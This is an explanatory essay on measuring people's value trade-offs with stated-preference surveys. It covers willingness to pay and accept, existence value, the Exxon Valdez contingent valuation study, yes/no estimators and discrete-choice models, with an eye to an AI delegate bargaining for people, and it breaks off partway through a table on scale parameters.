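# Measuring people's value trade-offs with stated-preference surveys, and how far an AI delegate could rely on them

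## Exchange rates between values and what it takes to measure them

In a stated-preference survey, people say what they would pay, what compensation they would accept, or which of several options they would choose. Economists have run these surveys since the 1960s, mostly to put money values on things that nobody sells, such as clean air over a national park. Researchers can also use the answers to work out how much of one valued thing a person would give up to get more of another.

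Anyone who bargains for other people needs to know how those people trade one value against another. A union negotiator who trades pay against pensions must have some idea of how the members weigh the two. An AI agent that made agreements for people would need the same knowledge, in a form explicit enough to act on. Here, "delegate" means any such agent, human or AI. For ordinary goods, the delegate can start from prices, because a person who buys both bread and coffee has shown roughly how they value one against the other at the margin. But people also care about many things that no shop sells, such as wetlands and archives.

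### The exchange rate as a ratio

Suppose a household says in a survey that it would pay $40 for a programme that restores a wetland and $10 for one that preserves an archive. On these answers, one restored wetland is worth four preserved archives to the household.

That "four" is an exchange rate between values: the number of units of one valued thing that a person would give up for one unit of another. Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution and define it as a ratio of two marginal utilities, where marginal utility (MU) is the extra wellbeing that a little more of something brings:

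exchange rate = MU(wetland) / MU(archive)

Nobody can observe marginal utilities, but money offers a way round. For a small improvement, the household will pay up to the point where the wellbeing it loses with the money equals the wellbeing it gains from the improvement. So its willingness to pay (WTP) for the wetland is roughly MU(wetland) / MU(money), and likewise for the archive. Divide one by the other and the marginal utility of money cancels:

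WTP(wetland) / WTP(archive) = MU(wetland) / MU(archive) = 40 / 10 = 4

This works only if the same household gives both answers, from the same starting point and in the same kind of payment. A single payment of $40 and a yearly payment of $10, for example, do not make a ratio of four. The changes must also be small. Suppose the household would pay $10 for a first archive but only $8, $6 and $4 for the next three. The four archives are then worth $28 to it, so it would sensibly refuse to take them in place of the $40 wetland. The rate of four holds only for small changes from what the household has now.

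The exchange rate between two goods can depend heavily on which one people are offered first. *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, by Carson and Czajkowski, gives a stylised example drawn from early work on air pollution. One sample of Chicago respondents would pay about $100 for cleaner air in Chicago, then $30 more for cleaner air at the Grand Canyon. A different sample, offered the Grand Canyon improvement first, would pay $60 for it and then $70 more for the Chicago one. Both samples would pay $130 in total, but the Chicago improvement is worth 3.3 Grand Canyon improvements in the first order and about 1.2 in the second. Economic theory allows for some of this difference, because people who have just paid for one good have less money left and may feel less need for a similar one, though Carson and Czajkowski concede that the difference is larger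 than many economists would expect. Taking each good's value from the sample that was offered it first gives a third rate, about 1.7. This is the one that matches the formula, because both values are measured from the same starting point.

A survey can also measure an exchange rate without using money. Hanley and Czajkowski (2019), in *The Role of Stated Preference Valuation Methods in Understanding Choices and Informing Policy*, describe a study by Moro and colleagues in villages on the western edge of the Serengeti, where illegal hunting for bushmeat threatens wildlife but also feeds poor families. Villagers gave their preferences over livelihoods that varied in time spent hunting, cattle owned and income from labour. To make up for one week of hunting forgone, a household needed between 0.5 and 9.5 extra cows, depending on its wealth. A delegate that bargained for the whole area at the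 average rate would badly misjudge the households at either end of that range.

### Paying and accepting

Willingness to pay has an exact definition. Write v(p, q, y) for the highest wellbeing a household can reach when market prices are p, its income is y, and q describes the state of the thing under valuation. If a programme improves q from q₀ to q₁, WTP is the amount that satisfies

v(p, q₁, y − WTP) = v(p, q₀, y)

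A household with an income of $50,000 and a WTP of $40 is therefore indifferent between $50,000 without the wetland programme and $49,960 with it. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least that the household would take to go without the improvement:

v(p, q₀, y + WTA) = v(p, q₁, y)

For a change that makes things worse, willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a household would pay to prevent it, and willingness to accept (WTA) is the least it would accept as compensation for putting up with it. Carson, Flores and Meade (2000) explain in *Contingent Valuation* that the right measure depends on who holds the right to the good. WTP applies if the household has to buy the improvement, while WTA applies if, for example, the household already owns a wetland that a developer wants to fill in.

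A delegate will often be selling one thing and buying another in the same trade. When it gives up an existing wetland to gain new archives, the relevant ratio is WTA for the wetland divided by WTP for an archive. If the household would need $80 to give up the wetland, the delegate should require about eight archives, even though the two WTP answers imply four.

### Values that leave no trace in behaviour

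Economists generally prefer to infer value from what people do. A revealed preference is inferred from choices with real consequences, such as how far to drive to reach a lake or how much extra to pay for a house beside a park. A stated preference comes from answers to survey questions about hypothetical or proposed options.

We can learn about use value, the value people get from experiencing a good directly, by observing their behaviour. But in 1967 the economist John Krutilla pointed out that people may be willing to pay for a wilderness they will never visit, simply because they like knowing it is there. Economists call this existence value, and group it with related motives, such as the wish to leave something for one's grandchildren, as passive-use or non-use value.

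The reason it escapes revealed-preference methods is easiest to see in the algebra that Carson and Czajkowski set out. Let x stand for everything the household buys and q for the state of the archive. With pure existence value, wellbeing takes the form

u = T[φ(x), q]

where φ sums up the satisfaction from purchases and T combines it with the archive. Since q sits outside φ, the best basket of purchases at given prices and income is the same whatever happens to q. If the archive burns down, the household is worse off and its spending does not change by a cent. When people both visit a place and care that it exists, q enters twice, as u = T[φ(x, q), q]. Purchases then do respond to q, but from them an economist can recover only φ, the part connected with use.

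Leaving out existence value distorts a ratio more than it distorts a single valuation. If $25 of the household's $40 for the wetland comes from walking there, while the whole $10 for the archive is existence value, an economist with perfect records of the household's spending would arrive at $25 and $0. Those two figures don't give a finite exchange rate.

Not everyone agrees that existence value should count. Carson and colleagues consider a choice between strip-mining an area for coal and making it a sanctuary for endangered species, closed to visitors, so that all of the sanctuary's benefits are passive. Some economists would count those benefits as zero. Others accept that they matter but deny that anyone can express them in money, and would leave the decision to politicians or experts. Carson and colleagues want to measure them because they hold that a gain in someone's wellbeing counts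 whatever its motive. Even if zero were the right value to use in public spending, a delegate could hardly adopt it, because it would then give up things its principals cherish but don't use, even for nothing in return.

Existence value can sometimes be measured without a survey. A real referendum on whether to provide a good captures it, and so does an experiment in which researchers actually sell and deliver the good. Legislators' votes are sometimes informative, though legislators tend to tie one good to others. Donations are a poor guide, because people can enjoy the result while leaving the giving to others. But real votes and sales cover few of the trades a delegate might face, and for most existence values a survey is the only source. Hanley and Czajkowski add that surveys can cover goods that do not exist yet, and that researchers can vary the options' features by design. The obvious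 drawback of surveys is that respondents do not actually pay.

### Checking a number that nobody can observe

True WTP is the amount that would leave a person exactly indifferent, and indifference is a state of mind. Bishop and Boyle (2018), in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, treat this as the basic difficulty. They define the true value as an estimate plus an error, which has two parts. One part comes from who happens to be in the sample, and it averages out to zero under proper sampling. The other comes from the method and may not average out. In their archery comparison, reliability is how tightly the arrows cluster and validity is whether they cluster around the bull's-eye, so arrows clustered tightly a metre to the left are reliable but not valid.

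Researchers cannot directly observe the true values that surveys try to measure, so they rely on indirect checks. They can assess a questionnaire's content validity by comparing its procedures with accepted practice, for instance with Johnston, Boyle and colleagues' *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*. This can expose a confusing description or an implausible payment scheme, but good procedure does not guarantee a correct number.

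The check most people ask for first is criterion validity, or agreement with real behaviour. Researchers put the survey question to one group, run an actual cash sale or a binding vote with another, and treat the real outcome as the standard. Bishop and Boyle regard this as the strongest evidence available, since the real outcome presumably contains much less bias. Carson and Czajkowski doubt that a true standard exists in more than a handful of cases. Real payments have their own distortions. For example, people who say in a survey that they would donate, and then do not, may be free-riding, in which case their donations understate what the good is worth to them. Cash sales are also practical only for some goods, and a method's success with hunting permits does not show that it works for the survival of a species. Finally, survey results can match real behaviour because two errors happen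 to offset each other.

Researchers can test whether survey answers agree with economic theory, a form of construct validity, without a real transaction. Fewer people should say yes as the cost rises, richer people should usually offer more, and a larger amount of a good thing should be worth at least as much as a smaller amount. Repeatedly failing such tests casts serious doubt on a survey. Passing them is weaker evidence, since answers can move in the right direction and still be far too high. A failure may also mean that researchers have misread the theory. For example, economists at first thought large gaps between WTA and WTP showed a defect in surveys, but in 1991 Michael Hanemann showed that standard theory permits gaps of any size when someone else fixes the quantity of the good.

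Convergent validity is agreement between methods meant to measure the same value, such as a survey and a travel-cost study of one lake. Methods that agree may still both be wrong in the same direction, and a disagreement does not show which method is wrong or whether both are. There is usually no behavioural method for measuring existence value, so the best available comparison is between survey formats.

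Researchers check stability by repeating the survey, which tests only reliability. Respondents who see the same questions a week later may remember their earlier answers. After several years, their circumstances may have changed. Bishop and Boyle cite surveys on an oil spill in Spain that found a significantly higher value in 2006 than in 2009, a fall the surveys' researchers attributed to the recession. Very noisy answers can make the test easier to pass, because with enough scatter two different averages become statistically indistinguishable.

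Bishop and Boyle conclude that validity is a matter of degree, and that how much bias is tolerable depends on the decision at hand. They have dollar amounts in mind, but a delegate using the exchange rate needs only the ratio between two amounts, and an error cancels out of that ratio if it changes both by the same proportion. Suppose the household would really pay only half of what it says, $20 instead of $40 for the wetland and $5 instead of $10 for the archive. The exchange rate is still four. If it would pay half of the stated amount for the wetland but all of it for the archive, the rate drops to two.

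### Preferences found or preferences made

All of these checks presuppose that there is a true value to be right or wrong about. Two hypotheses divide researchers on this.

Charles Plott named the discovered-preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, the hypothesis holds that each person has coherent preferences which do not always show in their decisions. Biases affect people's choices in unfamiliar tasks, but with enough incentive and experience, people make considered choices that reflect their stable underlying preferences. Braga and Starmer (2005) apply the idea to surveys in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*. On this reading, odd answers are errors in stating preferences and do not contradict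 standard theory. They distinguish learning how a situation works from learning one's own tastes, and *Preference Discovery* adopts this distinction. A respondent who sees a survey question about wetlands for the first and only time has had no practice at either.

The rival hypothesis is that people often construct their preferences as they answer. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, drawing on Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, distinguishes three views. People might have values that they report with some bias, as they do their body temperature. They might simply know their values, as they know the multiplication table. Or they might form their values in the process of answering. Slovic holds that the evidence fits this last view best. Standard theory requires that a person's preferences stay the same under equivalent descriptions of the options (description invariance) and under equivalent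 ways of asking (procedure invariance), and he reports that experiments have found violations of both.

People can work out an answer on the spot without constructing a preference in this sense. Carson and Czajkowski point out that economic theory has never required people to carry a full list of prices in their heads. The distinction depends on whether different ways of asking lead to the same answer. Practice and real stakes should bring conflicting answers together if people are discovering their preferences. If they are constructing them, the answers should keep varying with the wording and format, and the household's "four" is partly a product of the questionnaire.

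Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who founded much of this research with Tversky, objected in 1996 that Plott took rational behaviour for granted and used psychology only to explain the lapses. He drew an analogy with vision, where people overestimate distances in fog because blur is one of their cues for distance. The illusion is therefore also evidence of how people judge distance accurately.

But Kahneman thought that conflicting answers can sometimes still show what a person prefers. In 2015 emails that Sugden published, he described asking people whether they would buy a replacement for a lost theatre ticket, and whether they would still buy a ticket after losing the same sum in cash. People who first refused to replace the lost ticket often changed their minds after considering the lost cash, while those asked in the opposite order kept to their decision to buy. Kahneman took this informal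 result to mean that people regard one of the answers as closer to their "true self". But when he described a choice once in lives saved and once in lives lost, his respondents were dumbfounded to see that they had contradicted themselves, and could not say which answer was theirs. Sugden replied that any appeal to a true self still assumes underlying settled preferences, at least for the choice in question, and he doubted that people have them as often as Kahneman believed. Both men recognised that their disagreement was largely empirical.

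## Contingent valuation surveys

Contingent valuation is the most direct stated-preference method. Researchers describe a single change, such as restoring a wetland, and ask people how much they would pay for it or how they would vote on it at a given cost. The method is called contingent because the answers depend on the scenario described. The main difficulties are describing a purchase that people will take seriously and converting their votes into a dollar figure.

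### A survey from start to finish

The best-known contingent valuation survey was done for a lawsuit. On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. The State of Alaska wanted to claim damages on behalf of people who would never visit the Sound but still minded what had happened to it, so it paid a team of economists and survey researchers to estimate the monetary value of that loss. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) reports that the team spent 18 months on the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then questioned a national random sample of 1,043 people face to face, for about 40 minutes each.

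Respondents had to know exactly what they would be paying for, so interviewers spent almost half of the interview describing it, using maps and photographs to explain the damage. Searchers had found 22,600 dead birds, and scientists estimated that 75,000 to 150,000 had died, but no bird species faced extinction and the populations would recover within three to five years. When the team had to choose between two reasonable designs, it chose the one likely to produce the lower value. For example, interviewers showed no pictures of oiled birds.

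Respondents also had to believe that someone could deliver the change. Nobody can pay to undo a past spill, so the survey offered a programme to prevent another, in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years. It therefore asked what respondents would pay (WTP) rather than what compensation they would accept (WTA). Carson and colleagues accept that WTA was the right measure in principle, since the public had a right to an undamaged Sound. But people find it implausible that anyone would offer them money for a loss to public property, so the team settled for WTP, which should be no higher than WTA.

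The means of payment was a one-time federal tax on households, alongside a one-time tax on oil companies. The team had also tried higher oil prices as the means of payment in the pilots, but Iraq's invasion of Kuwait made petrol prices too unstable. They avoided yearly payments because focus group participants did not regard commitments longer than two or three years as firm.

Just before the vote, interviewers read out reasons for voting against, such as having more important uses for the money, so that nobody would feel obliged to say yes. Each respondent then voted for or against the programme at a randomly assigned cost of $10, $30, $60 or $120. Support fell from 67% at $10 to 34% at $120. A second vote followed, at a higher cost for those who had said yes and a lower one for everyone else. Finally, interviewers asked people why they had voted as they did and what they had believed about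 the programme, and gave those who only weakly supported it a chance to change their vote.

These last questions matter because some people who vote no do value the good. Economists call their no a protest answer if they are objecting to the scenario, for instance to who has to pay. About 18% of the respondents volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should bear the whole cost, and they were willing to pay much less than otherwise similar people. Researchers have no neutral way to handle such answers, because dropping the protesters assumes that they value the Sound as much as everyone else does, while taking their noes at face value probably understates what they would lose. Carson and colleagues kept the protest votes in their main estimate, a median WTP of $30, and calculated with a statistical model that the median would be $37 without the effect of the protests.

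They made similar corrections for people who had valued something other than the programme described. Some expected a worse spill than the last one, and correcting for beliefs about the damage lowered the median to $27. Others doubted that the escort ships would work, and correcting for this doubt raised the median to $42. With all three corrections the median was $48.

Protests are one error that may not cancel out of an exchange rate, because an oil spill has an obvious culprit and a decaying archive may have none. If protests lowered only the wetland's value, by the same proportion as in the Exxon Valdez survey, the household's rate of four would be measured as about 3.2.

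### Four ways to ask

The household that names $40 for a wetland and $10 for an archive is answering the open-ended question "What is the most you would pay?" Open-ended questions give researchers an amount for every person, which an exchange rate requires, but they are also the least trusted format. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) gave two reasons in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, written for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. People almost never have to put a price on a public good in daily life, so trivial details of the scenario can sway them. And a respondent who takes the question seriously may notice that they can make a point by naming a huge sum they won't have to pay. Johnston and colleagues add that in practice many people answer with zero or with unrealistically high amounts.

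A payment card makes the task easier because respondents pick from a list of amounts, but they can still exaggerate. In 2016, Christian Vossler and J. Scott Holladay worked out the assumptions under which open-ended questions and payment cards would reward honest answers, though Johnston and colleagues doubt that earlier surveys met them.

Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein introduced the single yes/no question in 1979, and it became the standard. Each respondent sees one cost and accepts or rejects it. Answering is much more like making an ordinary purchase or voting, but researchers learn very little from each person. If a household votes yes to a wetland at $30 and no to an archive at $15, we know only that it values the wetland more than twice as much as the archive. If it votes yes to both, we know nothing about their relative value to the household.

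A second yes/no question narrows the range. Someone who accepts $30 and rejects $60 has a WTP between the two. But the new cost changes what people think they are voting on. Carson and colleagues suggest that a person who has agreed to $30 may suspect that the government would waste the extra $30, while a person who has refused $30 may suspect that $10 would buy an inferior programme. Both suspicions produce more no votes and so lower the estimate. In the Exxon Valdez survey, this bias seems to have been small. When the team used only the first vote, its most cautious estimate of the mean fell by less than $2, and its other estimates rose somewhat.

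### Why a yes/no vote can be truthful

A question is incentive-compatible if a truthful answer best serves the respondent. In 2007, Richard Carson and Theodore Groves explained when survey questions have this property. In a later commentary, *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, they describe the main purpose of that work as extending the revealed-preference paradigm. They treat a survey answer as an action that a person takes for its consequences, like a purchase or a vote.

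Suppose a government surveys households about a wetland programme that would cost each of them A dollars in tax. One household thinks that its yes, compared with a no, would raise the chance of the programme going ahead from π₀ to π₁. In the notation used earlier for WTP, voting yes changes its expected wellbeing by

(π₁ − π₀) × [v(p, q₁, y − A) − v(p, q₀, y)]

The bracket measures how much better off the household is with the wetland and the tax than with neither, so it is positive exactly when the household's WTP is more than A. If π₁ is even slightly larger than π₀, the household therefore does best to vote yes when its WTP is more than A and no when it is less.

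The formula also shows what can go wrong. If the household thinks that nobody will act on the survey, π₁ equals π₀ and the whole expression is zero. The household then loses nothing by lying or answering carelessly, and economic theory gives no reason to expect one answer over another. Researchers therefore want a consequential survey, in which respondents believe that their answers may affect what happens and that they will have to pay if it does. Johnston and colleagues stress that this is necessary but not sufficient. The payment must also be compulsory, the answer must not influence anything else the household cares about, such as its future tax rate, and the household must accept the programme and its cost as described.

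Donation questions fail to measure value reliably because a household can say yes without having to pay. If a charity asks whether people would give $60 to restore the wetland, a household that values the wetland at $40 has a reason to say yes, since a yes makes the charity more likely to launch an appeal and the household can decide later whether to give. The survey can therefore overstate the wetland's value, while actual donations understate it because of free-riding.

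Researchers were slow to recognise this distinction. In their model question, Arrow and colleagues asked whether a person would be willing to "contribute (or be taxed)" a given sum, and they argued that nobody had a strategic reason to answer falsely. Under the later theory, their argument holds only for the tax. They also assumed that respondents would know the vote was hypothetical, but under the same theory that knowledge removes the incentive to answer truthfully. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 51 yes/no studies in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, and 22% of those studies used donations or other voluntary payments.

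An exchange rate requires at least two values, but the argument above covers only one vote. A household that expects to vote on an archive next might reject the wetland to save its money for the archive. Researchers can avoid this by asking one group about the wetland and another about the archive, but they then learn only the ratio between two group averages, which may not be any household's rate. In 2012, Vossler, Maurice Doyon and Daniel Rondeau showed that a series of yes/no votes can remain incentive-compatible if respondents treat each vote as independent of the others.

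### From votes to dollars

A yes/no survey produces a list of costs and the share of people who accepted each one. Whitehead and colleagues illustrate the next step with an exercise from a cost-benefit textbook by Anthony Boardman and others, which happens to concern turning farmland back into wetlands. The cost runs from $5 to $50 in ten amounts, and the share saying yes falls from 91% to 2%. Whitehead and colleagues gave each cost 100 imaginary respondents and fitted a logit curve, an S-shaped curve that the next section derives:

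Pr(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2.80 − 0.14A)))

This model predicts 89% support at $5 and about 1.5% at $50, close to the data. Support is 50% where 2.80 − 0.14A = 0, so WTP is 2.80 / 0.14 = $20. Because the curve is symmetrical, $20 is both the median and the mean.

The Turnbull estimator assumes no curve at all. It credits people only with the amount that the votes prove, so the share of respondents whose WTP lies between $20 and $25 counts as being worth $20 each:

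lower bound = sum over all costs of A × (share saying yes at A − share saying yes at the next cost up)

Here it gives $18. The Kriström estimator joins the points with straight lines instead of steps. It assumes that everyone would say yes at a cost of zero, and extends the last line down to a cost that nobody would pay. An adjusted version, which uses all the votes to set the slope of that extension, gives $21.

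| Estimator | How it treats the votes | WTP in the textbook example |
|---|---|---|
| Turnbull | Credits people only with a cost they are known to accept | $18 |
| Adjusted Kriström | Straight lines between the points, extended to zero support | $21 |
| Logit mean | The cost at which the fitted curve crosses 50% | $20 |
| Logit truncated mean | The same curve without its negative values | $21 |
| Logit median | The 50% point of a curve fitted to the logarithm of cost | $18 |
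| Linear | The area under one straight line fitted to all the votes | $21 |

Whitehead and colleagues call these six figures statistically indistinguishable. That seems inconsistent with the $3 gap between the Turnbull and Kriström figures, whose standard errors are only 57 and 40 cents. Still, a $3 difference would matter little for most purposes.

Real votes are much messier. Whitehead and colleagues applied the same estimators to 120 data sets from the 51 studies. The data sets averaged 433 respondents, or about 70 for each cost. In 22% of the comparisons between costs, support rose when the cost rose, which may be chance with groups this small. A more serious problem is that many people still say yes at the highest cost, which economists call a fat tail. On average 23% did, and the data don't show how much more they would have paid. The six estimators use different assumptions about this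 missing part of the curve, or ignore it.

If the fitted curve starts below 50% support at a cost of zero, the logit mean is negative, as if the typical person would have to be paid to put up with the wetland. This happened in 21 of the 120 data sets, and in another 13 the estimate was positive but not statistically different from zero. Together, these cases made 28% of the logit means useless for policy. A common fix is to truncate the curve by cutting off its negative part, but what remains is no longer a proper probability distribution. The average truncated mean was more than four times the average logit mean across all the data sets, and about one and a half times as large once Whitehead and colleagues removed the 21 negative cases. Both comparisons are rough because the averages mix dollars with other currencies.

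Whether a survey passes a test can depend on the choice of estimator. Whitehead and colleagues found 52 pairs of groups in which theory predicts that one should have the higher WTP, for example because it was offered a larger reduction in a health risk. At the 90% confidence level, the adjusted Kriström estimates differed in the predicted direction in 73% of the pairs, the Turnbull estimates in 60%, and estimates from the truncated mean, the logit median and the linear model in between 35% and 38%. The Kriström and Turnbull methods smooth out irregular votes before calculating the margin of error, which makes the results look more precise, and Whitehead and colleagues warn against relying on these methods alone.

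These problems are worse for an exchange rate than for a single price, because the uncertain number may be in the denominator. If the wetland is worth $40 and the archive is worth between $2 and $18, the rate could be anything from about two to twenty. Larger samples help a lot. For the two logit means, the usual formula for the margin of error gave intervals that were too narrow compared with those from a more flexible simulation method until samples reached roughly 1,100 and 1,900 people, and few of the studies were that large.

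### The oil-spill disputes and who paid for them

Estimates of total losses from the Exxon Valdez survey depend heavily on the statistic used. *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992), the original report to Alaska's Attorney General, multiplied the median WTP of about $30 by the number of English-speaking households to get $2.8 billion, which it called a lower bound. The median is the cost at which a proposal would just win a majority, but for total losses economists normally want the mean, which is higher because a minority of people would pay a lot. The Turnbull lower bound on the mean was $53.60, which gives $4.87 billion. A fitted curve that allowed for a group of people with no WTP at all had a mean of $79.20, which gives $7.19 billion. A delegate that bargains for a group would face the same choice of statistic. If the wetland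 had a median of $30 and a mean of $79 while everyone valued the archive at about $10, the wetland would be worth three times as much as the archive to the median member and nearly eight times as much to the group as a whole.

Almost all of this money was passive-use value. Jerry Hausman, Gregory Leonard and Daniel McFadden later estimated the direct loss from cancelled recreation in the Sound at about $4 million. An American court had ruled in 1989 that polluters could owe compensation for passive-use losses, so billions of dollars depended on whether contingent valuation was credible. Exxon settled the government lawsuits in 1991 for $1 billion, on top of the more than $2 billion it spent on clean-up and restoration.

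Both sides had a stake in the research they funded. Alaska, which stood to gain from a high figure, funded the survey. Exxon, which stood to gain from a low one, employed consultants who argued that contingent valuation could not reliably measure passive-use value. It also sponsored the conference that produced their main collection of papers, which Hausman edited in 1993. However, most of the Alaska team's discretionary choices lowered the estimate, and the team eventually published the questionnaire and the data. Neither interviewers nor respondents knew the sponsor, and respondents most often guessed that it was an oil company.

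The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules for future damage claims, asked a panel of social scientists whether to allow such surveys. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics, chaired the panel. NOAA was not entirely neutral either, since its administrator was the lead federal trustee for the Exxon Valdez claim. Arrow and colleagues did not find a total above $1 billion incredible in itself, because nobody has a reliable intuition about such totals. They worried more about asking people to value every possible spill and polluted river in turn. A household that would pay $50 to prevent each one might soon have promised its whole income. A value that is right for one programme on its own can therefore be far too high for the same programme among many. The panel also suspected that some people would be paying for the "warm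 glow" of supporting a good cause, in which case their answers would measure approval rather than the value of the good.

Even so, the panel concluded that contingent valuation could provide useful information about passive-use losses, under strict conditions. Researchers should:

- draw a random sample, keep non-response low and preferably interview people in person
- test the questionnaire carefully, including for the influence of the interviewer
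- ask for a yes/no vote on a payment, using WTP even where compensation is the right concept
- describe the programme accurately and check that respondents understand and accept it
- choose the more cautious design when in doubt, and publish the full questionnaire and data

The panel's conditions largely described the Exxon Valdez survey, because the Alaska team had already done most of what the panel asked for. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1996) point out in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct About Contingent Valuation?* that the panel gave a few items special weight as "burden of proof" requirements. One was that stated values should respond to the size of the good, which a later section discusses. The panel also suggested letting people say that they would not vote, but this turned out to make little difference. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1995), in *Referendum Design and Contingent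 Valuation*, added this option to the Exxon Valdez questionnaire. When they counted "would not vote" answers as votes against, neither the split of the votes nor the estimates of WTP changed.

The method returned to prominence after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. In 2017, Richard Bishop, Kevin Boyle and a team that included several researchers from the Alaska study published a valuation in *Science*. They concluded that the American public would support spending at least $17.2 billion to prevent the same injuries to the Gulf of Mexico.

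### Current guidance

In 2017 many reviewers still judged surveys by the NOAA panel's list, written before internet surveys and choice experiments became common. Johnston and colleagues wrote their guidance to replace it. They kept the referendum and, for public goods, made a single yes/no question the preferred format. They recommended that researchers who choose another format explain why, and that those who ask each person several valuation questions randomise the order.

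Johnston and colleagues dropped other conditions, including in-person interviews. Few researchers had followed that advice, and comparisons of internet surveys with other kinds had mostly found small differences in estimated value. Johnston and colleagues are more worried about where internet respondents come from. Many surveys use panels of volunteers, who may differ from the general population in ways that nobody has measured. They therefore recommend random samples from a known list. They also want at least four to six focus groups for most surveys, and evidence that respondents find the scenario credible.

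Johnston and colleagues no longer treat WTP as the default, which is perhaps the most useful change for a delegate that may have to give things up. They recommend asking about compensation (WTA) when it is the right measure and researchers can frame a believable question, such as one offering a tax cut in return for a worse environment.

The single yes/no question has since remained the "gold standard", as Whitehead and colleagues call it, though they are clearly uneasy about the data it produces. They see promise in asking each person a series of yes/no questions that vary both the cost and the features of the programme. In a survey about protecting hemlock trees from an insect pest, Christopher Giguere, Chris Moore and Whitehead found that such a series produced more precise values than a single question did. Using a series also makes a contingent valuation survey closely resemble a discrete-choice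 experiment.

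## Conjoint analysis and discrete-choice experiments

Contingent valuation puts a price on one programme at a time. When a household votes on a wetland, we learn little about how it would value a wetland half the size, or one combined with an archive. Conjoint analysis describes each option as a package of features and estimates the value of each feature. An AI delegate can then value a package that no respondent saw by adding up the values of its features.

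### From rankings to choices

Conjoint analysis grew out of a theorem that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964. It concerns a person who ranks combinations of two things, such as different numbers of wetlands and archives, without putting a number on the value of either. If the ranking is consistent enough, wetlands and archives can each be given scores whose sums reproduce the ranking. Consistency requires, for example, that someone who prefers two wetlands to one when there are no archives also prefers two to one when there are five archives. The two sets of scores share a unit, so a ranking alone can yield an exchange rate between wetlands and archives. Luce and Tukey called this conjoint measurement.

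According to Johnston and colleagues, market researchers turned conjoint analysis into a practical tool during the 1970s. It fit the economist Kelvin Lancaster's 1966 theory that people value goods for their characteristics. In 1986 Daniel McFadden showed that economists could apply the statistical models they already used for real choices to choices in conjoint surveys. Researchers have since surveyed people this way in hospitals and on trains, and about moral dilemmas over whose life to save. Recently they have also given such choices to language models.

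In a rating-based conjoint survey, people score each package, for instance from 0 to 10. If adding a wetland raises the average score by two points and adding an archive raises it by half a point, one wetland is worth four archives. This assumes that the step from 3 to 4 means as much as the step from 8 to 9. Respondents also have no clear reason to score truthfully, because it is hard to say what a government would do with a score of seven. A discrete-choice experiment asks people to pick one package from each of several small sets. This gives them more reason to be truthful than a rating does, but less than a single yes/no vote, because they may wonder how the researchers will combine a dozen answers.

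### How choices become coefficients

McFadden's random-utility model treats the wellbeing (or utility) that a household gets from option j as a predictable part plus a random part:

U_j = V_j + ε_j

V_j = 0.8 × wetlands + 0.2 × archives − 0.02 × cost in dollars

The coefficients here are for the invented household. The term ε_j stands for everything that affects the choice but is missing from the data, such as a fond memory of marshes or a moment's inattention.

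The household picks a wetland over an archive if its total utility is higher. To turn this into a probability, economists usually assume that each ε is an independent draw from the type I extreme value distribution, for which Pr(ε < x) = exp(−exp(−x)). Write D for the difference in the predictable parts, V_wetland − V_archive. If the wetland's random term happens to be e, the household chooses the wetland as long as the archive's random term is below D + e, which has probability exp(−exp(−(D + e))). Averaging over all possible values of e, with the substitution t = exp(−e), gives

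Pr(wetland) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + exp(−D))) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−D))

With two options, the choice probability follows the S-shaped logit curve that Whitehead and colleagues fitted to yes/no votes. With more than two, the probability of choosing option i is exp(V_i) divided by the sum of exp(V_j) over all the options.

Suppose the wetland costs $30 and the archive $5. Then V is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for the wetland and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 for the archive, and the household chooses the wetland with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1)), or 52.5%. In practice, researchers see only the choices and use software to search for the coefficients that would have made those choices most likely.

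Willingness to pay is the value of a feature divided by the value of a dollar. It is 0.8 / 0.02 = $40 for the wetland and 0.2 / 0.02 = $10 for the archive, so the exchange rate between them is four. Dividing 0.8 by 0.2 gives the same rate without the cost coefficient, which is why a survey like the one in the Serengeti can express a rate in cows.

Lancsar, Fiebig and Hole (2017), in *Discrete Choice Experiments*, use as a worked example a study by Ghijben and colleagues of drugs for atrial fibrillation, a heart disorder that raises the risk of stroke. The drugs lower that risk but can cause bleeding. In the simplest model, people would pay A$68 a month to cut their risk of stroke by one percentage point and A$67 to cut their risk of bleeding by the same amount, so they valued the two reductions about equally. If doctors had an antidote to the bleeding, the second figure fell to A$34, which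 made a one-point cut in stroke risk worth twice as much as a one-point cut in bleeding risk. A delegate that always valued the two equally would give bleeding too much weight when a drug had an antidote.

Lancsar and colleagues then analysed the same survey with a more flexible model that also used people's second choices. The value of the stroke reduction fell by about a quarter, to $50, while the rate without an antidote fell only from 1.02 to 0.92. Both dollar values used to calculate the rate depend on the same cost coefficient, so a change in that coefficient largely cancels out of the rate.

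### Why raw coefficients mislead across people

The household in the example would gain $10 from the wetland and $5 from the archive, net of cost, but it chose the wetland only 52.5% of the time. This is because the $5 difference is small compared with the noise. Each ε has a standard deviation of about 1.28, which equals $64 when a dollar is worth 0.02 units of utility.

Other people may answer with more or less noise than this. The logit formula allows for it with a scale parameter λ, which is higher when answers are less noisy:

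Pr(i) = exp(λV_i) / sum over all options of exp(λV_j)

Nobody can estimate λ separately, because it always appears multiplied by the coefficients. Suppose a second household has the same values as the first but half the noise.

| | First household | Second household |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated wetland coefficient | 0.8 | 1.6 |
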